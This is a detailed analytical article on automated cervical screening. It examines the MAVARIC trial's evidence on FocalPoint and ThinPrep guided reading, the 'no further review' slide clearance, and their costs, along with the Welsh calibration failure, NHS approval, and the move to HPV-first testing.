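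If the 22 slides that were not reviewed resembled those that were, cytoscreeners overlooked abnormal cells in the fields selected by the machines in about 63 of the 691 women identified by at least one method. Manual readers, who had to search the whole slide, missed 31. The machines mostly worked as designed, but cytoscreeners were worse at recognising abnormal cells in a few selected fields than at finding them on a whole slide.

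The review probably exaggerates the human share somewhat. The researchers mixed in ten slides that both methods had called abnormal, but these also came from women with CIN2+. A reviewer who knows that every slide comes from a woman with disease will look harder at a doubtful cell than a cytoscreener who expects nearly every slide to be normal. Adding normal slides would have shown how often the reviewers saw abnormalities that weren't there. Still, Halford and colleagues had found much the same in Australia, where 31 of 37 missed slides had abnormal cells in the selected fields. In most of those 31, the abnormal cells were in only about five of the 22 fields.

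The Manchester reviewers then looked for reasons why cytoscreeners had misjudged 39 of the slides.

| Reason | Slides |
|---|---|
| Few cells in the fields | 9 |
| Abnormal cells at the edge of a field | 7 |
| Dark, crowded groups of cells | 6 |
| Inflammation | 3 |
| Difficult to grade | 2 |
| Pale cells, small cells or blood | 3 |
| No reason found | 9 |

Guided reading creates a problem with cells at the edge of a field. In manual reading, the cytoscreener moves across the slide in overlapping steps, so a cell at the edge of one view will be nearer the middle of the next. In guided reading, the motorised microscope jumps between separate fields. This also gives the cytoscreener less context. A dark, crowded group of cells may be harmless if the slide has many similar groups but worrying if it is the only one, and ten or 22 fields may not be enough to tell.

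Boredom may also have contributed. All five cytoscreeners who were doing guided reading near the end of the trial strongly agreed that it was more monotonous than manual reading. Four of them found it easier to concentrate when reading manually, and none preferred the machines. All five reported physical discomfort with the ThinPrep microscope, including motion sickness, eye strain and back pain. The manufacturer later redesigned the microscope. Inexperience is a less likely explanation, because the disagreements were spread evenly over the three years. However, the cytoscreeners had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because the trial's rules prevented them from seeing where their guided readings had disagreed with the manual ones. One of them had suggested that seeing these disagreements would help.

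Rapid review made the difference between the methods look smaller. Of the slides finally classed as abnormal after guided reading, 232 had been negative at the first reading, compared with 176 for manual reading. A laboratory that used guided reading without rechecking every negative slide could expect to miss more disease than Manchester did.

Guided readers also reported fewer slides as inadequate (1.8% compared with 2.8%). They called 556 slides negative that manual readers called inadequate, while the reverse happened with 69. The ThinPrep approval trial had shown the same weakness. Kitchener and colleagues left these slides out of the main analysis, so the 8% excludes any disease that a repeat test might have found in those women.

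### Faster reading, small savings

Guided reading was much faster than manual reading in stopwatch timings, but the gain was smaller over whole working days. With the stopwatch, a first reading took about 5.3 minutes manually, 1.6 with FocalPoint and 1.3 with ThinPrep.

| | Slides a day | Slides a year |
|---|---|---|
| SurePath, manual | 42 | 9,028 |
| SurePath, FocalPoint | 75 | 16,063 |
| ThinPrep, manual | 40 | 8,511 |
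| ThinPrep, guided | 66 | 14,246 |

These figures imply that each cytoscreener could read 60% to 80% more slides. The stopwatch results differ partly because cytoscreeners have other work to do. They still had to give every negative slide a rapid review, and faster first readings produced more slides to review. Each person's daily rapid review time rose from about 1.3 hours to between 2.2 and 2.5 hours. Kitchener and colleagues estimated that a laboratory with 80,000 slides a year would need six full-time cytoscreeners instead of eight or nine.

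Guided reading cut staff costs from about £2.70 a slide to £1.60, but equipment and preparation costs rose from £2.97 to £3.85, so the net saving was at most about 30 pence a slide. Only one of the two companies' machines saved money overall, and the researchers kept the individual prices confidential. They assumed that each machine ran at full capacity, which would take more slides than an English laboratory normally handled.

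Reading slides is a small part of the cost of screening. Taking the sample, repeating inadequate tests, HPV testing, colposcopy and treatment brought the total to £37.48 per woman with manual reading and £35.60 with guided reading. The cost per case of CIN2+ detected was almost the same, at £2,838 for manual reading and £2,892 for guided reading.

Per 1,000 women, manual reading cost £1,880 more than guided reading and found 0.9 more cases, so each additional case cost about £2,100. Both differences are uncertain. If the NHS were willing to pay £5,000 for an additional case, there was an 80% chance that manual reading would be good value. That chance ranged from 25% to 97% depending on which manufacturers' prices the researchers used.

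To estimate what the missed cases would mean over a lifetime, the researchers used a computer model of infection, precancer, cancer and screening. For 10,000 women, it gave these results, with future costs and life-years discounted:

| | Manual reading | Guided reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancers | 69 | 72 |
| Deaths from cervical cancer | 12 | 13 |
| Lifetime cost | £1,820,306 | £1,694,394 |
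| Life-years | 268,240 | 268,235 |

Manual reading would save an average of about four more hours of life per woman than guided reading, at a cost of £27,863 for each life-year saved. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, which advises the NHS on value for money, usually accepted treatments below £20,000 and was reluctant to accept those above £30,000. With other plausible assumptions about the accuracy of guided reading, the cost ranged from £11,881 to £36,229, so it is unclear from the model whether manual reading is worth the extra money.

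The conclusion reversed when the researchers counted quality of life. Guided reading was cheaper and gained about 16 more quality-adjusted life-years per 10,000 women than manual reading. These units give less weight to time spent ill or distressed. Guided reading did better because it sent fewer healthy women for colposcopy, and the model assumed that the distress of a false alarm lasted six months. The researchers warned that the weights for distress, which came from foreign studies, were very uncertain. If women stop worrying as soon as their colposcopy is clear, the benefit is smaller than the model estimated. British studies had also found that women preferred a test that missed less disease, even if it gave more false alarms.

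### Why earlier trials pointed the other way

MAVARIC had far more cases of confirmed disease than the trials that led to the machines' approval. Its main result is based on 691 women with CIN2+, while the ThinPrep approval trial had only 139 slides with HSIL or worse, too few to rule out a small loss of sensitivity. But size does not fully explain why the results differ, because the FocalPoint Guided Screener trial found a large and statistically significant gain in sensitivity.

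Part of that gain may have come from letting the machine choose slides for a second reading. In Manchester, every negative slide got the same rapid review whichever method came first, so the machine had no such advantage. Manual readers in England also had a lighter workload. They read about 40 slides a day, roughly the number at which Renshaw and Elsheikh expected manual reading to match the machines. But their hourly pace was similar to that in the ThinPrep approval trial, so fatigue may matter more than speed.

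The earlier evidence most like MAVARIC's agrees with it. Roberts and colleagues had ThinPrep slides read both ways and found that guided reading had a relative sensitivity of 0.93 for high-grade disease, although their study was too small to be convincing by itself.

One weakness of MAVARIC is that its checking procedure treated the two methods slightly differently. Senior staff settled the manual result before taking the guided result into account. If guided reading had flagged a slide that manual reading had passed, they reviewed it knowing that the two disagreed, and could overrule the guided result. If they did, the woman would not have had a colposcopy, so any CIN2+ she had would not have counted in guided reading's favour. This may have made guided reading look somewhat worse than it was, but it can't account for the 46 slides on which cytoscreeners had passed abnormal cells.

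The trial also took place in one laboratory, with a handful of guided readers. Manchester's reporting rates were in the middle of the national range, but the confidence interval reflects only chance differences between slides, not differences between readers. A laboratory with more careful guided readers or less careful manual ones could have had a different result.

The completed ThinPrep study in Scotland suggests that using tissue as the main outcome matters. The study randomly assigned about 110,000 samples across six laboratories to guided or manual reading. Guided readers reported 1.45% of slides as high grade and manual readers 1.38%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For low-grade results, the figures were 7.87% and 7.5%. The Scottish researchers considered guided reading safe and more efficient, but because tissue was not the main outcome, they could not tell whether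 the two methods found the same amount of CIN2+.

But the two countries differ most clearly in their low-grade results. With ThinPrep slides in Manchester, guided readers reported 4.5% as low grade and manual readers 5.5%, and most of the missed CIN2+ was on slides of this kind. The Scottish guided readers seem to have been quicker to treat a doubtful cell as abnormal. Manchester's guided readers might have caught some of the 46 misjudged cases by doing the same, but they would have saved less time, because each doubtful cell means a full reading of the slide.

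## MAVARIC: how much disease was in the cleared slides

FocalPoint marked 4,569 of the 20,882 slides (21.9%) in the Manchester trial "no further review". They included slides from 10 of the 321 women with CIN2+ (3.1%) and 4 of the 184 with CIN3+ (2.2%). Among routine screening slides, the share for CIN2+ was lower, at 2 of 222 women (0.9%).

These figures are more informative than those from the earlier laboratory studies because a cytoscreener later read each NFR slide in full, without knowing the machine had cleared it, and women with abnormal readings had the usual follow-up.

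### What the full readings found

The final result was negative for 4,360 of the NFR slides (95.4%). Another 110 were inadequate, 95 had low-grade abnormalities and four had high-grade ones. The machine had cleared 7.9% of all low-grade slides and 1.4% of all high-grade slides (4 of 295). In the Swiss and Italian series described earlier, it cleared none of 149 high-grade slides.

Some of the low-grade results were probably human overcalls. Of the 57 low-grade NFR slides with an HPV result, 25 (44%) came from women without the virus, compared with 30% of those in the most suspicious rank.

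117 women with NFR slides were referred for colposcopy, and 28 of them never attended. Of the other 89, 67 had no precancer, 12 had CIN1, six had CIN2 and four had CIN3+. Two of those four had CIN3, one had a glandular precancer or cancer, and one had a squamous cancer at the earliest invasive stage. If CIN2+ was as common among the 28 who did not attend, about three more cases went undiagnosed.

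The 110 inadequate slides are a separate problem with leaving slides unread. A laboratory that relied on the machine's result alone would have told those women that their test was negative, when a reader would have asked them to repeat it.

### Routine slides and the rest

Routine slides came from women who had answered an ordinary invitation, attended without one or were repeating an inadequate test. Most of the others came from women with an earlier abnormal result or treatment, or whose doctor had a clinical reason for the test. The middle column below shows Kitchener and colleagues' counts for all slides minus their counts for routine slides. The 95% intervals are exact binomial intervals, which suit small counts.

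| | Routine | Non-routine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides with a known rank | 17,231 | 3,651 | 20,882 |
| Slides cleared | 3,740 (21.7%) | 829 (22.7%) | 4,569 (21.9%) |
| CIN2+ cleared | 2 of 222 (0.9%) | 8 of 99 (8.1%) | 10 of 321 (3.1%) |
| Interval for CIN2+ | 0.1% to 3.2% | 3.6% to 15.3% | 1.5% to 5.7% |
| CIN3+ cleared | 1 of 133 (0.8%) | 3 of 51 (5.9%) | 4 of 184 (2.2%) |
| Interval for CIN3+ | 0.02% to 4.1% | 1.2% to 16.2% | 0.6% to 5.5% |

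The machine cleared about the same share of slides in both groups, but the share of CIN2+ cases it missed was nine times as high in the non-routine group. If the ten missed cases had been divided between the groups at random, eight or more would have been in the non-routine group only about one time in 600. The size of the difference is much less certain, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to 40.

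The American label already keeps high-risk slides out of the machine. In the trial, a Manchester laboratory following that rule would have had to read the 829 non-routine NFR slides, or 18% of its NFR slides, but would have avoided clearing eight of the ten cases. That is one case for every 104 extra slides read, compared with one for every 1,870 routine NFR slides.

Disease was about twice as common in non-routine women, which raises the number of cases per cleared slide but doesn't by itself raise the share of cases missed. That share was higher in these women either because the machine is worse at scoring their slides or because the trial was better at finding disease that wasn't visible on their slides.

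There is good evidence for the second explanation. Many non-routine women were due for colposcopy whatever their slide looked like. Among women with NFR slides, 11% of non-routine women had a referral, compared with 0.7% of routine women. Across both machines, 16 women had CIN2+ but would not have been sent for colposcopy on either reading, and only two of them were routine attenders aged 25 to 64. Such disease must also exist among routine women, but the trial had almost no way of finding it.

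Better detection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Manchester reviewers examined the cases that guided reading had missed and found that six were NFR slides that manual readers had flagged. Only two of the ten cleared cases were routine, so if those six are among the ten, at least four of the six were non-routine. Four visible cases out of 99 is still over four times the routine share, although a difference based on so few cases could more easily be due to chance.

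Incomplete or mistaken request forms weaken the rule. The forms gave no reason for the test in 0.7% of the trial's samples, and Kitchener and colleagues note that sample takers sometimes labelled non-routine samples as routine by mistake. If one in ten of the non-routine slides had been treated as routine, the laboratory could expect to clear about one more case, in addition to the two expected among the routine slides.

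### What two cases can establish

In their abstract, Kitchener and colleagues call NFR "very reliable" and say that it would have missed less than 1% of CIN2+ on routine slides. That matches their data, but the figure is based on only two women whose CIN2+ would have been missed, and a third would have raised it to 1.4%. A trial of this size would still find two or fewer such cases about 18% of the time if the true missed share were 2%, and about 4% of the time if it were 3%.

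Showing that the true figure is below 1% would take a far larger study. If seven of 1,500 women with CIN2+ had cleared slides, the upper limit would be 0.96%, just under 1%. At the rate of disease in Manchester, finding 1,500 women with CIN2+ would take about 116,000 routine slides, nearly seven times as many as the trial had.

The trial shows that the machine is far better than chance. Clearing 21.7% of routine slides at random would have missed about 48 of the 222 cases. This is much harder to see from negative predictive value, the measure the researchers had planned to use. It was 99.95% for the machine's routine NFR slides and would have been 98.7% for a random choice.

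Undetected disease could change the missed share more than chance does. Of the 3,740 routine women with NFR slides, 3,714 had no referral. If 2 in 1,000 of the unreferred routine women in every rank had CIN2+ that both readings missed, there would be about seven more cases among the NFR slides and 26 more among the others. The missed share would then rise from 0.9% to 3.7%. An HPV test might have found those seven women, though reading their slides would not have.

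Kitchener and colleagues recommended HPV testing and three years of follow-up for women whose slides were marked NFR and were also negative on manual reading. HPV testing would be a fairly efficient way to look for undetected disease, because they expected about 15% of women with negative slides to have HPV. That would leave roughly 560 of the 3,714 women needing a closer look.

### Slides with no rank

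The machine's rankings are available for only 20,882 of the 23,404 slides in this part of the trial. BD could not recover rankings for the other 2,522 from the machine or its backup tapes. About 728 of these slides probably never had a ranking because the machine had failed to process them, and a laboratory would read such slides anyway.

The missing slides include those of 45 women with CIN2+. If the machine had cleared these at the same rate as the other CIN2+ slides, the NFR group would include one or two more cases. It would have had to clear 13 of the 45 to double the overall share of cases missed to about 6%, which seems unlikely unless the slides went missing for a reason related to their scores.

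The published totals for NFR slides also disagree. Kitchener and colleagues give 4,910 in one passage, but their tables add up to 4,569. The larger number probably covers all the slides that the machine cleared, including some whose detailed ranking was later lost. The extra 341 would be 19% of the roughly 1,800 processed slides with missing ranks, which is close to the share that the machine usually clears. The discrepancy therefore seems harmless, but the share of disease missed has to be calculated from the smaller set, because only that set has disease counts for every rank.

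### Clearing more than a quarter

NeoPath's chief executive had expected regulators to eventually let the machine clear more than 25% of slides. Because people read every slide, the Manchester data show roughly how much disease the laboratory would have missed by also leaving the lowest review ranks unread, starting with rank 5. The table covers routine slides only, and its last column shows the number of slides cleared per case of CIN2+ missed in each additional group.

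| Slides left unread | Share cleared | CIN2+ missed | CIN3+ missed | Slides cleared per case in the added group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFR only | 21.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1,870 |
| NFR and rank 5 | 38.6% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 323 |
| NFR and ranks 4–5 | 54.5% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 229 |
| NFR and ranks 3–5 | 70.3% | 19.4% | 17.3% | 136 |
| NFR and ranks 2–5 | 86.0% | 31.5% | 32.3% | 100 |

At the low end, the biggest increase in risk is between slides marked NFR and those in rank 5, which were nearly six times as likely to come from a woman with CIN2+. The risk then rises gradually until rank 1, where one slide in 16 came from a woman with CIN2+. The counts are small, but chance alone would produce such a large first increase only about one time in 80.

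This supports a limit somewhere near the one NeoPath chose. Raising the share of slides cleared from 21.7% to the full 25% would have cleared another 568 routine slides and, at rank 5's average rate, missed one or two more cases. Raising it to 38.6% would have missed 11 cases, or 5.0% (interval 2.5% to 8.7%). That loss is no longer negligible, and whether a programme should accept it is a matter of judgement.

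The table only approximates what a higher threshold would do. The ranks are relative to each batch, which in Manchester held at least 120 slides. A real threshold would use the score itself and might separate the slides a little better.

The same ranking worked less well on non-routine slides. About 10 in 1,000 non-routine NFR slides came from women with CIN2+, compared with 16 in rank 5, 11 in rank 4 and 16 in rank 3. The score clearly picked out the most suspicious slides, but among the rest it hardly separated women with disease from those without. One would expect this if many of these women had disease that left little trace on the slide.

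### The quick look at cleared slides

Each NFR slide had a rapid review before its full reading, but this safeguard did very little. All four slides from women with CIN3+ stayed negative at rapid review. At full reading, manual readers graded at least three of the NFR slides from women with CIN2+ as high grade, so the rapid reviewers had missed abnormal cells that readers with more time recognised.

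Kitchener and colleagues write that reviewers called 26 NFR slides abnormal and that the worst disease among those women was CIN1. Their table, however, lists 29 abnormal slides and another 45 inadequate ones, and it puts all 12 cases of CIN1 among the slides that stayed negative. One of the six cases of CIN2 is on a slide whose result changed, either because of the rapid review or because the laboratory ran the slide again. Rapid review can therefore have caught at most one case of CIN2+ in ten.

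With only ten cases, the true rate could be as high as 45%. But it is probably low, because a hurried reviewer tends to miss the same sparse or mildly abnormal cells as the machine. Elsewhere in the trial, rapid review found abnormal slides that the first reader had passed, so reviewers were making a real effort.

The 90-second review was also a poor use of time. Reviewing 4,569 slides at that speed takes about 114 hours, for at most one case. The full readings took about 407 hours at the speed timed in the trial and flagged at least six, or one for every 68 hours. Full readings of the 829 non-routine NFR slides alone would have taken 74 hours, and those slides included eight of the ten cases. A laboratory with some time for cleared slides would probably do better to read the riskiest ones fully than to review all of them quickly.

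The result also weakens the Italian evidence, because Bulgaresi and colleagues relied on rapid review to find disease in their NFR slides. If the Manchester researchers had done the same, they would have found at most one case and estimated the missed share at about 0.3%, a tenth of the share they found through full readings and colposcopies.

### What the savings were

Kitchener and colleagues also estimated the savings from using the scanner as a stand-alone device, with NFR slides sent either to rapid review or straight to the archive.

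| | Manual reading | NFR with rapid review | NFR without rapid review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cost per slide | £2.63 | £1.46 | £1.39 |
| Preparation and equipment per slide | £2.66 | £3.72 | £3.62 |
| Total per slide | £5.29 | £5.18 | £5.01 |
| Total per woman, with follow-up | £36.02 | £34.42 | £34.27 |
| CIN2+ found per 1,000 women | 13.09 | 12.42 | 12.42 |
| CIN3+ found per 1,000 women | 7.71 | 7.45 | 7.45 |

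Without rapid review, NFR saved £1,750 per 1,000 women and found 0.67 fewer cases of CIN2+. That is about £2,600 saved for each case missed, which the researchers round to £2,500. On these figures, a health service willing to pay more than that to find a case should have people read every slide.

The figures don't fit the rest of the trial, however, because leaving slides unread can't miss more cases than those slides contain. Finding 12.42 cases per 1,000 instead of 13.09 is a loss of 5.1%, but only 3.1% of the CIN2+ was on NFR slides. Among the 23,404 women in this part of the trial, a loss of 0.67 per 1,000 is about 16 cases, but there were only ten on the NFR slides with a known rank.

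Leaving 21% of slides unread should save at most about 21% of reading costs, but staff costs in the table fall by 44%. The table's staff cost of £1.46 and its confidence interval are also identical to those the researchers give elsewhere for FocalPoint's guided reading. The "stand-alone" analysis therefore appears to have used the costs and detection rates of the whole guided system, in which case both the savings and the lost cases would come mostly from guided reading.

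The same unit costs allow a rough estimate for NFR alone. A full first reading cost £1.47 in staff time and a rapid review about 41 pence. Skipping both for 21% of slides saves about 40 pence per slide, averaged over all slides, but the scanner adds 96 pence. If people read all the other slides in full, the laboratory would spend about 56 pence more per slide with the machine. To break even, the machine would have to clear about half the slides, which would mean missing close to a tenth of the CIN2+.

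This is probably too pessimistic. The equipment price may include guided-reading microscopes that a laboratory using only NFR would not need, and leaving slides unread also saves on follow-up. In the trial, 26 women on routine screening who had NFR slides were referred for colposcopy, at roughly £300 each, or 45 pence for every woman on routine screening. On that basis, NFR on routine slides would have roughly broken even.

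Because so few cases were lost, even a small net saving would look good. Two cases were lost among 17,231 routine women, so a saving of 30 pence per woman would amount to about £2,600 per lost case, the same rate as in the published analysis. The economics of NFR therefore depend on a few pence per slide, and the manufacturers' confidential prices could easily make it look either worthwhile or not.

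Two other parts of the published analysis are unreliable. In the comparison with rapid review, the researchers seem to have calculated the cost per case of CIN2+ by dividing each method's cost by the other method's cases. The correct figures are almost equal, at £2,752 for manual reading and £2,771 for NFR. The researchers also estimated the cost of leaving ranks 4 and 5 unread, but they assumed about 30 cases of CIN2+ per 1,000 women, when those ranks held about five.

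### Why NFR passed and guided reading failed

The researchers advised against guided reading but said that NFR deserved further consideration, although both use the same machine and software. Guided reading failed mainly because cytoscreeners misjudged abnormal cells that the software had shown them. NFR doesn't require anyone to judge a field. It relies only on the slide's score, which was nearly always right for routine slides.

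On routine FocalPoint slides from women aged 25 to 64, guided reading missed 31 cases of CIN2+ that manual reading found. At most two of those cases were on NFR slides. Manual readers missed 12 of the 219 cases in the same group, several times as many as were missed because the machine cleared the slide.

Still, the 8% for guided reading and the 0.9% for NFR aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that NFR is nine times safer. The 8% is a net figure that takes into account the cases guided reading found and manual reading missed, whereas NFR can't find any cases to offset its losses. The 8% also covers every slide, including non-routine ones, for which the matching NFR figure is 3.1%. And guided reading was used on the slides that held nearly all the disease, while NFR was applied only to those on which the machine had detected least.

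It is fairer to hold guided reading and NFR to the same standard. The researchers' margin for guided reading was a loss of five percentage points from an assumed 79%, which is a relative loss of 6.3%. NFR would have met that margin on all slides combined, with an upper limit of 5.7%, and on routine slides, with an upper limit of 3.2%. It would have failed on non-routine slides alone, with 8.1% missed and an upper limit of 15.3%. However, nobody had set a margin for NFR in advance, and a programme might reasonably set a stricter one for a procedure in which no person sees the slide.

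The clinical results therefore favour a combination that laboratories used before the Guided Screener existed, in which the machine clears the lowest-scoring routine slides and people read all the others in full. Kitchener and colleagues noted that this would need no guided-reading workstations and called for a cost-effectiveness analysis of NFR on routine slides. Their own costings appear to be for the guided system they had advised against.

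## England after MAVARIC: approval of unread slides and the switch to HPV testing

The NHS Cancer Screening Programmes approved FocalPoint's NFR function in July 2011, six months after Kitchener and colleagues published the MAVARIC report. Some laboratories in England and Wales then used it for several years, with a person looking quickly at every cleared slide. By January 2020 none still used it, because the programme had started testing every sample for HPV first, so most women's slides no longer needed reading.

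### What the NHS approved

Source BioScience (2011), the machine's British distributor, announced the approval on 13 July and described the cleared slides as "requiring no human examination". A week later, LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011) repeated the phrase. The phrase was wrong for England, where NFR replaced only the first full reading, as Denton, Nuttall and colleagues (2013) explain in the second edition of the official guide, *Implementation of 'No Further Review' (NFR) using the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler*. Someone still had to give each cleared slide a rapid review, or a rapid preview, a similar quick look before the main screening. By February 2012 the distributor had changed its wording to "no primary manual examination".

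The English rules differed from the American label in other ways too.

| | American label | English guide |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of slide | Conventional smears and SurePath | SurePath only |
| Most the machine may clear | 25% | 25% |
| Human look at cleared slides | Not required | Rapid review or preview of every slide |
| Women with earlier abnormal results | Kept out of the machine | Allowed, as were samples from colposcopy clinics |

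The last row is hard to defend. Denton and colleagues cite MAVARIC to justify it, but Kitchener and colleagues had said that NFR would miss less than 1% of CIN2+ only if laboratories restricted it to routine samples. Without that restriction, the machine had marked about 3% of the CIN2+ cases in Manchester as NFR, and rapid review had caught at most one case in ten. The practical harm was probably smaller, since many of the women with non-routine samples were due for colposcopy anyway.

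Denton and colleagues also write that NFR is at least as sensitive as a human first reading. This is right if the machine is considered alone. It sent on 97% of the women with CIN2+ in Manchester, and manual readers found 93% of the known cases. But people still read the slides that the machine sends on, so a laboratory using NFR can miss cases at either step. If the machine and the readers missed different women, the laboratory would find about 90%.

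According to the guide, the machine chose which slides to clear by comparing each slide's score with a threshold set during calibration. If no more than 25% of a batch scored below the threshold, the machine cleared all of those slides. If more did, it cleared only the lowest-scoring quarter of the batch and sent the rest to a reader. The 25% was therefore a limit applied in addition to the threshold, as the American wording had suggested. Laboratories had to report any change of more than five percentage points in the share cleared, and could not release NFR results until someone had explained the change.

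### Eleven high-grade slides in Wales

The English guide is strict about calibration because of a failure in Wales, where four laboratories tested FocalPoint on 45,317 SurePath slides between 2006 and 2011. Nuttall's doctoral defence presentation, *An evaluation of the quality improvement potential of computer assisted screening technology* (2018), describes the failure. In the first of three studies, the laboratories found one high-grade slide among 2,842 marked NFR. In the second they found 11, and Nuttall calls the rate in December 2009 and January 2010 unprecedented. Biopsies showed CIN3 in seven of the women and CIN2 in two. If the machine marked a fifth of the 16,932 slides the investigators examined as NFR, about one NFR slide in 310 was high grade, nine times the rate in the first study.

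The investigators concluded that the machine was working to specification. However, the laboratories had calibrated it only once, on 250 slides, and used that calibration at all four sites. Two of the sites were seeing unusually high levels of high-grade disease at the time. Nuttall attributes the errors to "algorithm super-saturation", in which abnormal slides disrupt the sorting of the others when there are more of them than the calibration allowed for.

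This explanation is incomplete. If the machine compares each slide's score with a fixed threshold, abnormal slides elsewhere in the batch can't cause another to fall below it. Either the scoring depended partly on the batch, or the threshold had never suited those laboratories' slides. The second is plausible because all four sites shared a single calibration.

BD raised the calibration set to 1,000 slides and added continuing checks, and the English guide adopted the new procedure. Laboratories needed a new calibration every month, and also after a merger, a change of stain or coverslip, or publicity that brought in a rush of women at higher risk. They could not use NFR for women outside the ages of 25 to 64, or for slides taken in on a short contract to clear a backlog.

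Rapid reviewers presumably caught the 11 slides, since NFR slides had no full reading. They did much better than the rapid reviewers in Manchester. Nuttall mentions that some staff distrusted the machine and spent almost as long on rapid review as on a full reading. This may be why they found more, but it would also have used up much of the time that NFR saved.

When the investigators rescanned the affected batches with NFR switched off, the fields the machine selected contained abnormal cells. The software had located the cells but still scored the slides as probably normal. Showing a reader the ten selected fields from each NFR slide might therefore catch some of the machine's mistakes.

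### Three years after an NFR result

The Welsh researchers also followed women after a negative result, which MAVARIC had not done. *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (Nuttall, Hillier and colleagues, 2019) compared women whose slides the machine had cleared with women whose slides a person had read as negative. The counts below are from Nuttall's presentation.

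| Within three years | NFR | Manual negative |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 8,130 | 93,473 |
| CIN2+ | 19 (0.23%) | 366 (0.39%) |
| Of which cancer | 2 (0.025%) | 21 (0.022%) |

The rate of CIN2+ was about 40% lower after a "no further review" result (95% confidence interval 5% to 62% lower). There were too few cancers to compare.

Nuttall (2018) calls NFR "demonstrably superior" to manual screening in the abstract of the doctoral thesis *An evaluation of the quality of improvement potential of computer assisted screening*. The comparison can't show that, because the NFR group was the fifth of slides that the machine scored lowest for abnormality, while the manual group included slides of every kind. Even if people and the machine were equally good at reading any given slide, the NFR women would have had less disease later. A fair test would compare them with women whose slides the machine had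 also scored low but a person had read in full.

The researchers also counted only NFR slides that had passed the rapid quality-control review. The 11 high-grade slides are therefore not among the 19 cases, and the result applies only to NFR with this review, which England required. The study supports the more modest conclusion that a woman with a cleared slide was at no greater risk of CIN2+ than the average woman with a manual negative, whom the programme already waited three years to recall.

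Guided reading did worse in Wales, as it had in Manchester. Among 19,655 women whose slides were read from the ten selected fields alone, 0.53% had CIN2+ within three years.

### Few machines, and no published audit

Cervical Screening Wales was the first service to sign up. Source BioScience (2011) announced in December that the service would start using NFR in January 2012, but Castanon dates its first use to October. The first English customer was Pennine Acute Hospitals NHS Trust in Greater Manchester, which handled about 180,000 samples a year, according to Source BioScience's *Pennine Acute Hospitals NHS Trust Signs Up to BD FocalPoint* (2012). York followed in February 2013 with the seventh machine the distributor had installed (Source BioScience, *Half Year Report for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2013*, 2013).

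No later count appears to exist, and neither the NHS nor the distributor seems to have published how many slides the machines cleared. The guide required every laboratory to calculate each year how many abnormal slides the machine had wrongly marked NFR, using the same method as for its cytoscreeners. Those results don't seem to be public either. Wales and Pennine together handled about 400,000 samples a year. At the Welsh rate, the machines would have marked about 84,000 of these NFR, compared with 3.6 million tests a year in England and Wales.

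Only about half the programme used SurePath, which limited uptake. Cost limited it too. Nuttall estimated that NFR would spare Wales 46,042 full readings a year, worth £291,906 at ordinary staff rates or £399,184 at overtime rates. The machines cost £420,000 a year. However, the distributor had valued the Welsh contract at no more than £600,000 for about three and a half years, or roughly £170,000 a year. The two prices may cover different equipment, but at the lower one NFR would have saved over £120,000 a year.

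Some laboratories valued the machine because they could not find enough cytoscreeners. Nuttall's presentation from February 2018 describes NFR as still in use and reports that several British laboratories could not have kept screening without it. The NHS withdrew its guide in January 2020 because the programme no longer used the equipment, according to the guide's web page, Public Health England's *Cervical screening* (2013).

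BD continued to sell FocalPoint elsewhere. BD (2016) presented it as part of a new American product line, and BD (2022), a European sales brochure, still listed the guided version as approved for sale. BD (2024) announced an agreement with Techcyte to offer software that guides people through digital images of slides. The BD business that sells SurePath has since become part of Waters, a maker of laboratory instruments. It is unclear whether Waters still sells FocalPoint.

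### HPV testing first

HPV-first screening reverses the order of the two tests. The laboratory first tests the liquid sample for high-risk HPV and examines the cells under a microscope only if the result is positive. A woman who tests negative returns to routine screening.

Wales switched to HPV-first screening in September 2018. In England, about 5% of women had HPV-first screening in 2016/17, and the full switch came around the end of 2019. The British Association for Cytopathology's *eSCAN* (2019) reported in October that the reorganisation was taking longer than expected and that many experienced staff would leave. England had 51 cytology laboratories in 2016/17 and was reducing them to eight. Wales went from 13 in 1999 to one.

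In the Canadian HPV FOCAL trial, described in *A randomized controlled trial of Human Papillomavirus (HPV) testing for cervical cancer*, about 92% of women tested negative for HPV. The share who tested positive fell from 24% at ages 25 to 29 to under 4% at 55 to 59. If 8% to 15% of 3.6 million samples are positive, laboratories have about 290,000 to 540,000 slides to read, or 36,000 to 68,000 for each of eight laboratories, including the slides that NFR could not clear. On the Italian cost estimate, a laboratory clearing slides at the rate seen in practice needed about 91,000 slides a year for the machine to pay for itself.

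England's laboratories also stopped using SurePath, the only kind of slide on which the NHS allowed NFR.

### The same result in HPV-positive women

Denton and colleagues had barred NFR for samples from HPV-first pilots because nobody had evaluated it there. The Manchester figures give a rough idea of what might have happened if they had allowed it.

An NFR result multiplies the odds that a woman has CIN2+ by the likelihood ratio:

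likelihood ratio = share of diseased slides cleared / share of healthy slides cleared

This ratio was 0.9% / 22.0%, or 0.041, for routine slides and 8.1% / 23.1%, or 0.35, for the others. If 1.3% of women have CIN2+, as among Manchester's routine attenders, the odds of having it are 0.013 / 0.987, or 0.0132. Multiplying these odds by the routine ratio of 0.041 gives 0.00054, or about one case in 1,850 cleared slides.

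Suppose instead that the laboratory scans only HPV-positive slides. If 13% of women have HPV and they include nearly everyone with CIN2+, about 10% of HPV-positive women have CIN2+.

| Share of women with CIN2+ | Cases per 1,000 cleared slides, routine ratio | Cases per 1,000 cleared slides, non-routine ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 37 |

The cleared slides would include about eight times as many cases per 1,000 as before. This assumes that the ratios also apply to HPV-positive women, which nobody has shown. Also, the routine ratio is based on two missed cases, and at 10% prevalence its confidence interval alone gives a range of 0.5 to 16 cases per 1,000.

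The routine ratio is the better guess for women who attend after an ordinary invitation. Nearly all CIN2+ is HPV-positive, so the diseased slides would be mostly the same as before, and the machine should clear the same few at the same threshold. In Geneva, HPV was about as common among women with low-scoring slides as among those with high-scoring ones, which suggests the machine would still clear about a fifth of the healthy slides.

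On those assumptions, NFR would miss about one case of CIN2+ for every 10,000 women screened, whether every woman has a slide read or only HPV-positive women do. It would save the laboratory about 2,170 full readings per 10,000 women under the first system, but only about 260 under the second.

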